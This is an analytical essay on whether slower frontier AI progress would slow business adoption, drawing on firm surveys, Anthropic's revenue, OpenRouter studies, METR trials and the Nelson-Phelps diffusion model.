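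None of this evidence measures the size of the overhang. Scores based on GPT-4 understate what the models of late 2026 can do, and they record assessors' expectations, which may differ from what happens in an office. The survey also misses work that AI does without a worker. Only 7.6 per cent of receptionists use generative AI, but that figure doesn't count a clinic that has an AI answer the phone instead of hiring a receptionist. The labs' chat logs can't replace the survey because they contain no data on people who don't use AI.

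### From a released model to changed work

Before a new model changes how a firm works, the firm usually has to buy it, get legal and security approval, connect it to company data, test it, redesign tasks and train staff. Good figures on how long this takes are scarce. John O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, estimates in Kiplinger that legal review of an AI contract takes nearly 15 weeks and that a large enterprise takes nine to ten months to get from evaluation to signature. He suggests 12 to 24 months until the system is in production.

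O'Connell doesn't name the analyses behind the first two figures. Some firms clearly move faster. He cites Deloitte's finding that the number of companies with at least 40 per cent of their AI projects in production was on course to double within six months. That would be quick progress from a low base, though he takes it as a sign of slowness. According to Big Technology, the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 to 11,900 between December 2025 and June 2026, though some of them must have been existing customers who started spending more.

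A more capable model does little to shorten legal review or security approval. Lawyers want to know who is liable and where the data goes, and security staff want to know what the system can open and change. An agent that can do more raises more of these concerns. O'Connell thinks frequent new models are close to a liability in regulated industries, because compliance staff must document, test and defend every material change. However, better models let some firms build software they would otherwise have bought. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house.

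Connecting a model to company data can be the most expensive step. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface and concluded in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that complex uses depend on giving the model the right context. Some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise themselves to supply it. A stronger model can help by making sense of messy records and writing the connecting software. Big Technology reports that engineers at Cloudflare rebuilt a product in three days with OpenAI's Codex, spending $1,100 on tokens. But no model can look up knowledge that employees, such as experienced underwriters, have never written down.

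Testing is the step that ought to benefit most from better models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, called models' abilities "jagged": they excelled at some hard tasks, failed at simpler ones, and struggled to recover from basic errors in long workflows. Models have improved a good deal since, but as long as their performance is uneven, a firm can't assume that a model that writes an excellent legal summary will also process an invoice correctly, so it has to test each use separately. A more reliable model would pass these tests sooner, although a firm that has already approved an older model must repeat them to switch.

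Redesigning work is slow mainly because people have to agree on it. Only a quarter of procurement leaders told the research firm Gartner they had redesigned roles because of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6 per cent of respondents with the best financial results from AI were more likely than the others to have rebuilt their workflows, though this doesn't prove that rebuilding caused the results. A better model could reduce the need for redesign if it can do an existing job as it is currently defined, or increase that need by making the old division of labour pointless.

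Many firms have neglected training. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's small-business programme. Only 18 per cent of the AI users had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 77 per cent of all respondents wanted more training and resources. Users may need less training with better models, because they don't have to phrase requests so carefully. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a task rose from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. They couldn't tell whether the models had improved or the users had learned to delegate. The cause is crucial to predicting the effect of a capability slowdown, because users would keep learning even if the models stayed the same.

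### Invention, application and diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation of such delays in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing applications that use them, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations take up the applications and adapt to them. They argue that diffusion can go no faster than people and institutions change, and that it is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, the pace of invention has little effect on the pace of diffusion, so slower invention should not delay it much.

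*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasts of capability have since moved much earlier, and the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, but 69 years is still a long delay between machines being able to do all work and doing it.

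The main reply is that capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply new technologies, and that AI might now do this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that firms have to build many supporting systems around a weak model but could easily take on an AI that works like a remote employee. Use might therefore jump when such agents arrive, before firms have finished integrating the earlier models.

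If this is right, better models lower *c* as well as raising *g*, and a capability slowdown would hold back adoption in both ways. The reply is convincing for some barriers. An agent can write connecting software, draft a compliance file and teach employees how to use it. But it can't accept legal liability or give itself permission to read a hospital's patient records. The McKinsey figures also provide little support for the reply so far. Smaller organisations presumably need fewer approvals, yet large ones account for nearly all the recent growth in agents.

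### The electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a parallel with the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. By 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But making these changes often required a new factory, and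 owners whose old factories still made money had little reason to build one.

A firm that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is in much the same position as the factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept his shafts. The parallel is weaker on timing, because AI runs on computers that firms already have, which is one reason Appel and colleagues give for its fast spread. AI can also help a firm plan its new process, which an electric motor could not do for a factory.

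A more serious problem with using the case to predict the effects of a slowdown is that electrical technology kept improving throughout those forty years. Power also became much cheaper, which David counted among the reasons electrification finally took off. The history shows that adoption can lag decades behind an invention, but not that factories would have electrified just as fast with the motors and electricity prices of 1890.

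### How much of the overhang is real?

The National argues that the bottleneck is organisational, but the METR trial it cites is evidence against that view. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers carry out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

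These developers had no procurement department to wait for and no office routine to redesign, yet *g* was negative for this work. METR's likely explanations included the developers' deep knowledge of the projects, the size and complexity of the code, and the unreliability of the models, whose suggestions the developers accepted less than half the time. Someone who knew only the models' scores on coding tests would have wrongly inferred a large overhang.

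That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and kept them out of the trial. Between the trials, the models had improved and developers had become better at using them. To the extent that better models explain the change, the unused capability of early 2025 became useful only because frontier development continued.

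The developers' mistake about their own speed is also a reason to distrust self-reported gains. According to The FRED Blog, American workers say AI saves them 2.2 per cent of working hours, and 80 per cent of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey say it makes them more productive. Firms report much less. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of the executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations scaling AI rose by six points in a year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may have to wait for the gains, as factory owners did, but if large gains were easy to get, one would expect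 more firms to report them.

Some capability goes unused because it isn't worth its price, even though it works well enough. About one in five of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. The firms that switched from Fable 5 to something cheaper left capability unused for this reason. They might return to it if the price fell, even if neither the model nor the way they work changed.

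The evidence that existing models are underused is probably strongest for ordinary office work. Bonney and colleagues found that among firms whose staff use generative AI, 85 per cent use it for writing or editing but only 47 per cent for analysing documents, and 65 per cent use it for three tasks or fewer. Many of these firms could copy what other firms already do with the same models. The evidence is thinner for agents that run whole processes. Large organisations are scaling them quickly, so they evidently work in many places, but no survey has yet compared the work agents could take over with the work firms have given them.

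## Has adoption risen when capability jumped?

If many firms are waiting for better models, adoption should speed up after a large improvement. Software developers often cite November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, as an example of such an improvement. *November Inflection* (2026), an article for software engineers, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought a small gain had moved the models "across an invisible capability line". Developers had used coding agents before, but the new ones could work for hours and get the result right.

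Many businesses started paying for Anthropic's products soon afterwards. In April 2026 Ramp (2026) reported that the share of firms paying Anthropic had risen from 24.4 to 30.6 per cent in one month, the company's largest monthly gain in three years of data. Its revenue grew even faster:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple of previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
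| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2 billion | about 1.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | about 2.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over $11.5 billion | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 1.5 |

The figures for the two third quarters come from Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported three of the others from documents for investors. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is an estimate. Data from Sacra, which researches private companies, imply revenue of about $35.3 billion in the year to September 2026, and subtracting the other three quarters leaves $2 billion. The estimate could be wrong by a few hundred million dollars, but growth was probably slowing before Opus 4.5 and clearly sped up after it.

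The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from 1,500 to 11,900. This may have taken nine months rather than the six that Big Technology's dates imply, because Sacra dates the second figure to 30 September. These customers supplied 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of about $2.2 million each.

Anthropic took some of its growth from OpenAI. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), Anthropic received about 40 per cent of first-time buyers' spending in early December, half by early January and over 73 per cent by mid-March. Many of these buyers would presumably have chosen OpenAI if Opus 4.5 had not been released, so Anthropic's revenue overstates the model's effect on total adoption. But switching can't explain all of the growth, because at $17 billion a quarter Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, more than the roughly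 $50 billion that, according to Mint, the big technology firms were earning from AI in late 2025.

### Was it the model?

Use began to grow some time after the release of Opus 4.5. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) points out that the model attracted little attention at first. Then, in December, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suddenly seemed able to do things that had never been possible before. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* also remarks on the odd delay.

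Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, credits changes to the harness, the software that controls the model. A coding harness passes the model an instruction, tests the code the model writes, and has the model try again if the code fails. A model that usually succeeds on its third attempt is tiresome for someone who has to test each attempt by hand, but it can be very useful when the harness does the testing.

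*Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes a sceptic who said that capability was exactly the same as two months earlier and only the attention had changed. Another commentator replied that the friction had changed, and that agents had gone from a proof of concept to something like solid junior programmers. Both could be partly right, since a better harness removes friction without changing the model. But developers had used harnesses with earlier models for months without this result, so the model probably mattered too.

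If harnesses account for much of the gain, adoption could keep growing during a capability slowdown, because programmers can improve a harness while the model stays the same, possibly without the lab's help. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, is now less sure that agents need a harness from the company that made the model. He built his own harness, with difficulty, and Microsoft told him it now uses a single harness with models from several labs.

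Price is another possible cause. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.5, a third of what it had charged for Opus 4.1, so the lower price may have attracted some customers.

Some of the spring's growth, and some of the slowdown that followed, probably had little to do with capability. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a spring craze for "tokenmaxxing", when some companies tracked employees' token use on dashboards and leaderboards. Leaderboards give employees a reason to use more tokens whether or not the extra use is productive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and by summer many firms were trying to cut costs.

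### Three releases on OpenRouter

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, studied the effects of individual releases more closely. He collected daily figures on how many tokens each model processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, between 11 January and 11 April 2025. After removing old models and merging test versions with finished ones, he had data on 249 models.

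He then examined three releases. For each, he chose existing models that seemed likely to compete with the new one and checked whether their use fell as the new model's use rose. A fall would suggest that customers had switched to the new model. If no rival's use fell, the new model had probably enlarged the market.

| Release | Type of model | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (5 February) | Fast and cheap, but not state-of-the-art | No rival lost use |
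| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) | Frontier model, strong at coding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost use, but other labs' models did not |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March) | Frontier model, free at first but with limits on use | No obvious change |

Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped at once and settled within a few weeks, though it could keep growing more slowly after that. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only one of the three that was not a frontier model, most clearly enlarged the market. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly gave Anthropic's existing customers a better model. Fradkin thought Gemini 2.5 Pro had enlarged the market too, but wanted to see what happened once Google lifted the limits.

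His method requires that nothing else affected demand at the same time, and that the release didn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. A developer who had bought Gemini directly from Google and then moved to OpenRouter would look like new demand. OpenRouter also grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in those three months, so the arrival of new users could have hidden a rival's loss of customers to a new model.

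*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced this preliminary study in December. It covered more releases and also examined the total number of tokens on OpenRouter, which should have risen unusually fast after a release that brought in a lot of new work. The total stayed close to its trend after every major release except Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI. That exception is poor evidence that greater capability attracts new use, because xAI had made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and at least one popular app offered the model free.

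They also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers probably include more established companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using the two most popular existing models immediately fell steeply. Here too, firms that already used AI switched models.

However, the trend might not have continued without the releases. Major models came out every few weeks in 2025. Suppose each of them led some firms to start projects that took six months to build. The growth from one release would overlap with the growth from the next, and the total would rise smoothly even if new models caused all the growth. Demirer and colleagues compared models over about twenty days on either side of a release, which is too short to detect an effect that takes months to appear.

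Such delays are likely, because firms have to approve, connect and test a system before they use it widely. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, suggests that customers often stay with older models on OpenRouter because experimenting is expensive or because they have built applications around those models.

Both OpenRouter studies cover 2025. Demirer and colleagues' data end in early December, just before the excitement about Claude Code, so they can't show whether that jump in capability brought in more new work than earlier jumps did.

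### When models improved and adoption stalled

US business adoption levelled off in the second half of 2025, but AI capability kept rising. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best model's score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

Google gained customers unusually fast in November 2025 after releasing Gemini 3, but the share of firms on Ramp that paid for AI was 45 per cent, the same as in October. A survey that Mint cites found that 12.6 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI every day at work in August 2025, up from 12.1 per cent a year earlier. Between those dates, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before it answers. Thompson ranks o1 with ChatGPT and Opus 4.5 as a turning point.

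Kharazian, Ramp's economist, still thought capability was the cause. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, he wrote that adoption had grown rapidly earlier in 2025, when models made a "step-change", and that the effect had since faded. He thought adoption might grow rapidly again if models improved that much again, or if other firms copied the uses that early adopters had found. He considered both likely, but the copying more so, because adoption was still rising in retail, construction and manufacturing, where relatively few firms used AI.

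His explanation fits the sequence of events but is hard to test. Epoch's index shows steady progress throughout, with no pause that would explain the stall. If observers recognise a step change only when customers respond to it, adoption will always seem to follow step changes.

The stall may have had other causes. Mint suggests economic uncertainty and middle managers who quietly drop AI projects, and cites a survey in which 45 per cent of executives said their returns from AI were below expectations. Some measures also did not stall. Allen reports that the adoption rate measured by the Census Bureau grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, and that workers' use of generative AI grew fastest in the quarter to November.

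Breadth has since grown again on both main measures:

| Period | Firms on Ramp that pay for AI | US firms that use AI (Census) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45% | 17.3% |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 17% to 20% (December to May) |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.6% (to 4 October) |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25.0% (to 1 November) |

December's gain in Ramp's data was the largest since mid-2025, according to Briefly's *Business spending on OpenAI models jumps to a record, new data shows*. The gain coincided with the new coding agents, but OpenAI also had its strongest month in some time, so Opus 4.5 can't explain the whole gain. Ramp changed its method in June 2026, so its figures from before and after the change are hard to compare. The range for December to May is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

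The Census rate rose by about 45 per cent in the year to November 2026, compared with the 68 per cent that Allen reports for the year to September 2025, even though models improved much more in the later period. The two figures come from differently worded questions, and high percentage growth is easier from a small base. Still, if the breadth of adoption closely followed capability, one would expect a clearer acceleration.

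### Why flat spending is not flat use

Adoption also seemed not to rise with capability in August and September 2026, when Ramp found that token spending had stalled. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models, at least, were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out at the beginning of September, but total spending stayed about the same.

But prices fell far enough that flat spending could hide a lot of growth in use. According to Ramp, businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in early September. A firm spending $1,000 a month could therefore buy about 870 million tokens in March and 1,470 million in September, an increase of 69 per cent.

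Ramp found that AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent in October while the average price of tokens fell by 21 per cent, so firms must have bought roughly 29 per cent more tokens than in September (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29). Spending on tokens alone rose by 0.5 per cent at Anthropic and 2.1 per cent at OpenAI, and using those figures instead gives increases of about 27 and 29 per cent.

Prices fell partly because the labs cut them. Roytburg reports that OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent. The average price firms paid per token also fell because they moved to cheaper models. It rose when Anthropic released Fable 5 and when OpenAI released Sol, but soon came down again both times.

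More tokens don't always mean more work. An agent that rereads a whole set of files at every step can use ten times as many tokens as a well-designed one and produce the same program. A cheaper model may also need more attempts. The growth in useful work is therefore uncertain, but when prices are changing this fast, token counts are a better measure of how much firms use AI than spending is.

Flat spending suggests that something besides price increased demand. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent lower price at one provider of an open-weight model was associated with about 11 per cent more tokens for that provider. Some of those tokens came from competing providers, so the response of the whole market must be smaller. If a 10 per cent price cut by every provider would raise token use by well under 10 per cent, the cut by itself would reduce total spending in the short run.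 Spending held steady in 2026, perhaps because firms found new uses or because better models made AI worth using for more tasks. The estimate dates from 2025 and may not apply to the labs' own models.

The stall in Ramp's spending figures is consistent with the growth in Anthropic's revenue, which rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, because a quarterly total can rise even if monthly revenue has stopped growing. For example, if Anthropic had earned an invented $3.0, $3.8 and $4.7 billion in April, May and June, and then $5.7 billion in each of the next three months, its quarterly revenue would have grown by nearly 50 per cent with no growth after July.

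Spending also stalled only briefly. By October it had reached a new high, and the top 1 per cent of firms were spending slightly more per employee than at their July peak. Two months is too short a time to conclude that firms no longer respond to better models, especially when August is a holiday month and a firm may need half a year to start using a new system.

### "Good enough" since GPT-4

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, disputes that businesses already have all the AI capability they need. He argues that people have been calling models good enough since GPT-4 and have repeatedly been wrong.

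Prices on OpenRouter provide a test of his argument. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers who were satisfied with GPT-4 could have cut their bills to almost nothing, but the average price they paid per token stayed roughly the same during 2025 because they moved to better models. On the researchers' capability index, where GPT-4 scored 0.24, half of all tokens came from models scoring above 0.30 in January 2025 and above 0.44 in December. Most of these customers did not buy the best model, but they kept moving to better ones as the frontier advanced.

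The figures for 2026 are less favourable to Ball, since firms on Ramp have moved some of their work to cheaper models and pay much less per token. Many of these firms apparently have more capability than their current work requires. But the cheaper models they chose, GPT-5.6 Terra and the recent Sonnet models, are far more capable than GPT-4 and would not exist if the labs had stopped in 2023. Moreover, a firm can judge whether a model is good enough only for the tasks it has considered giving to AI.

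The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measures some of the work that earlier models could not do. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

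Agents can therefore do about 39 more of every 100 such projects now than they could have if the frontier had frozen in October 2025, though better harnesses might have made a few of those 39 possible anyway. Even a short freeze would have made a difference. Anthropic reports scores of about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, so agents limited to those models could do only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2 could in November.

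The index measures what agents can do, which may differ from the work firms give them. But freelance projects avoid some of the obstacles that slow other uses. A client who commissions a finished design from an agent doesn't have to reorganise an office or give the agent access to customer records. Clients could therefore start using agents for these projects fairly soon after the agents become capable of them, if the agents are cheap and reliable enough.

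### What would have happened anyway?

Opus 4.5 raised adoption only if adoption would have been lower without it, and nobody can observe a 2026 without Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues note that researchers would ideally give a new model to randomly chosen users and withhold it from the rest. They had no such experiment, and simply comparing adoption before and after a release mixes the effect of the model with those of the harness, price, publicity and season.

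The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 came closer to an experiment, because an export-control order determined when customers lost the model. If total AI use had fallen while it was unavailable, that would be fairly good evidence that access to frontier models affects adoption. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for many firms to come to depend on it, so we can't learn much from the suspension about the effects of a long capability slowdown.

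Firms' plans give a rough estimate of how many would have adopted AI without a jump in capability. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. According to TechInformed (2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these plans with later use. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Most of them had probably answered before the excitement about coding agents, yet the agents hardly raised adoption above what firms had planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans and later use were similarly close in the first half of 2025.

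Expected and actual use matched less closely later in 2026. In surveys from December to early May, between 20 and 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, but by 1 November 25 per cent were using it. Some firms with no plans to use AI may have adopted it because models improved, though lower prices could have had the same effect.

The intensity of AI use changed much more abruptly than the number of firms using it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the number of firms using AI was almost exactly what firms had predicted. Thompson's account of agents helps explain the difference. One person can direct several agents, each of which uses far more computing power than a chatbot, so a small number of enthusiastic users can increase demand enormously. A survey that counts firms would miss nearly all of this growth, because most of those users work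 at firms that had already adopted AI.

The plans are still an imperfect guide to what would happen if AI progress slowed. A firm that said in late 2025 that it would soon start using AI may have been counting on labs to release better models.

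## If the frontier slowed, when and in which direction would adoption change?

A capability slowdown would probably affect adoption gradually, because firms would spend some time learning to use the models they already had before they ran short of new things to adopt. An old model from growth economics gives a rough idea of how long that might take. But slower progress could also speed adoption up, because buyers would have less reason to wait for a better product.

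### Following a moving frontier

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner than others. They distinguished the technology that is available, *T*, from the technology in practice, *A*. For AI, *T* can stand for what the best released models can do, and *A* for the capability that firms actually use. In their model, *A* grows in proportion to the gap between the two:

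d*A*/d*t* = φ(*T* − *A*).

The constant φ (phi) measures how quickly firms catch up. Nelson and Phelps made it depend on managers' education, but for AI it would also reflect legal review, messy data and the other barriers inside firms. Under this rule, a new capability takes an average of 1/φ years to come into use. O'Connell's estimate that a large enterprise needs 12 to 24 months to get an AI system into production would put φ between 0.5 and 1.

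Suppose the frontier *T* grows at a steady rate λ (lambda). In the long run the ratio of *A* to *T* settles down, which means that *A* must also grow at rate λ, so d*A*/d*t* = λ*A*. Putting this into the first equation gives

λ*A* = φ(*T* − *A*), and therefore *A*/*T* = φ/(φ + λ).

So φ determines how far firms lag behind the frontier, but in the long run λ determines how fast both the frontier and firms' use of AI grow. If φ is 0.25 and λ is 0.5, firms use a third of what is available. That share would rise to a half if firms caught up twice as fast or if the frontier grew at half the pace. A survey of unused capability would show the same improvement in both cases, even though firms would be using more AI than they otherwise would have in the first case and less in the second.

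The example below is illustrative, since nobody has measured φ or λ for AI on a common scale. *T* starts at 100 and has been growing at λ = 0.5, or about 65 per cent a year. Slow adopters have φ = 0.25, an average delay of four years, so their *A* starts at 33.3. Fast adopters have φ = 2, an average delay of six months, and start at 80. The frontier then carries on as before, drops to half its pace (λ = 0.25) or freezes (λ = 0). Writing *r* for φ/(φ + λ) at the new pace, and *T*₀ and *A*₀ for the starting values, the solution is

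*A*(*t*) = *rT*₀e^(λ*t*) + (*A*₀ − *rT*₀)e^(−φ*t*).

| | Slow adopter, after one year | Slow adopter, after three years | Fast adopter, after one year | Fast adopter, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 55.0 | 149.4 | 131.9 | 358.5 |
| Half pace | 51.2 (−7%) | 98.0 (−34%) | 112.9 (−14%) | 188.2 (−48%) |
| Freeze | 48.1 (−12.5%) | 68.5 (−54%) | 97.3 (−26%) | 100.0 (−72%) |

After one year of a freeze, slow adopters use an eighth less capability than they would have without it, and after three years they use less than half as much. The early loss would be easy to miss because their use still grows by 44 per cent in the first year.

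If the frontier moved at half pace, use would still grow by more each year. *A* rose by 13.1 points in the year before the slowdown, and it rises by 17.9, 21.1 and 25.7 points in the three years after it begins, though its percentage growth falls. Anyone who compared each year with the one before would think PYMNTS's headline, that a slowdown won't slow adoption, was correct, even though slow adopters would end up using a third less than they could have.

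The frozen path also shows how much of the growth comes from models already on sale, because firms adopt these models at the same speed whether or not better ones arrive. In the first year, slow adopters' use would normally grow by 21.6 points, and existing models account for 14.7 of those points, or 68 per cent. Over three years, existing models account for only 30 per cent of the growth. With these numbers, Mikhailov's argument holds for most of the growth in the first year but not for most of the growth over three years.

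A slowdown would hurt fast adopters more, and sooner, than slow ones, because they have little existing AI left to adopt. If fast adopters are also the firms that spend most on AI, the slowdown would first affect a small number of very large customers.

### Does a wider gap make firms adopt faster?

These results depend on the assumption that firms adopt faster when they have more to gain. Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model in which practice follows the frontier at a fixed delay. With the same starting values, slow adopters would be 2.2 years behind. A freeze would then have no effect for 2.2 years, while firms adopted what the labs had already released, and after that *A* would stop at 100. Nelson and Phelps thought this version unreasonable because the delay ought to depend on how profitable the unused techniques are.

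A third possibility is that firms can absorb only so much change each year, however good the models are. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested something like this in an interview with Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, described in Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). Tan thinks that models have advanced quickly while society's capacity to absorb them has more or less reached a limit. If slow adopters could add only 16.7 points a year, their initial speed in the example, they would need four years to catch up with a frozen frontier, and the freeze would not slow their adoption until then.

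| How slow adopters follow the frontier | Loss from a freeze after one year | Loss after three years |
|---|---|---|
| They close a fixed share of the gap each year | 12.5% | 54% |
| They follow at a fixed delay | none | 33% |
| They can add only a fixed amount each year | none | none |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the two quarters after Opus 4.5 and its coding agent caught on. This could not have happened if customers had already been absorbing AI as fast as they could, so it is evidence against a fixed limit, at least on how intensively they use AI. The number of American firms using AI fits a fixed limit or delay better, since it rose almost exactly as much as firms had predicted before the new agents attracted attention. A slowdown might therefore reduce the intensity of use within months but not affect the number of firms using AI until much later.

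Breadth also differs from *A* because it has a limit. Once every firm pays for AI, breadth can't grow, whatever happens at the frontier. In October Kharazian, Ramp's economist, wondered whether adoption had reached the top of its S-curve, where growth slows because most potential customers have already bought. That may have been premature, because monthly growth in the share of firms on Ramp that pay for AI picked up to 1.0 percentage points that month, according to Ramp Economics Lab.

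### Thresholds and prices

In the model, capability is a smooth quantity, so a slightly better frontier always leads to slightly more use, but many tasks don't work that way. A bank may have no use for an AI model that gets one loan file in five wrong, but a great deal of use for one that gets one in five hundred wrong. If the bank needs a *T* of 150, it has to wait about 10 months at the original pace in the example, 19 months at half pace, and forever if the frontier freezes. Better staff training or faster legal review would not help, because φ has no effect on a task that no AI model can do yet.

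Models are also already good enough for some tasks. In the same interview, Glyman compared models to people with different IQs. For a job that needs an IQ of 120, he said, progress from 70 to 115 is enormously valuable, but going from 120 to 150 may add nothing. He said accounting might be such a job. He thinks a simpler model could do the work that accounts for perhaps most of the spending on frontier models. Ramp has a commercial interest in this being true. Glyman added that new models might change this again.

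Economists have long disagreed about which of these cases is typical of new technologies. According to David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, Edwin Mansfield's early studies assumed that an innovation's features and potential users stay the same. In these studies, firms adopt the innovation one after another as they learn that it is profitable. If AI spreads this way, a freeze would hardly affect adoption until nearly every firm that could profit from existing models was using them.

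David's own work starts from the observation that many technologies are at first profitable only for some firms, or only in some of their departments. The others would be right not to buy the technology even if they knew everything about it. Adoption then spreads because the technology and the conditions for using it improve, and it stops when they stop improving. AI adoption evidently involves both Mansfield's process and David's. An accountant who could use a chatbot the way her colleague does, but hasn't got round to it, is one of Mansfield's cases, and the bank with the loan files is one of David's.

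The model also leaves out the price of AI, which fell steeply during 2026. Lower prices make AI worth using for more tasks even if its capabilities don't improve, so falling prices could offset part of the effect of a capability slowdown on adoption.

How large a part is uncertain. Glyman said that over the previous two months AI had stopped following the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it gets cheaper that they spend more on it in total. But token use kept growing while spending stayed flat, and lower prices probably caused part of that growth.

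The fall in the average price also overstates how much cheaper AI has become for a given customer. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent in August, but TechCentral.ie reports that the median cost per token fell by only 7.6 per cent among teams that used more than ten million tokens in both July and August. Much of the difference presumably came from cheap models' growing share of all tokens. Prices might fall more slowly during a frontier slowdown if it also delayed small, efficient models, or faster if it freed chips for inference.

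### Waiting for something better

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that when firms decide whether to adopt a technology, they consider what they expect to come next as well as what is on sale. David concludes from this that a government policy that speeds up innovation can delay adoption, because firms fear that whatever they buy now will soon be obsolete. If so, a policy that slows innovation might bring adoption forward.

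To illustrate when this would happen, suppose a firm plans three years ahead and ignores interest. Adopting AI costs it 100, mostly for connecting the model to its data and training its staff, and today's model would be worth 60 a year.

| Choice | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep today's model | 3 × 60 − 100 | 80 |
| Wait a year for a model worth 100 a year | 2 × 100 − 100 | 100 |
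| Wait a year for a model worth 70 a year | 2 × 70 − 100 | 40 |
| Adopt now, then pay 20 to upgrade to the model worth 100 | 60 + 2 × 100 − 100 − 20 | 140 |

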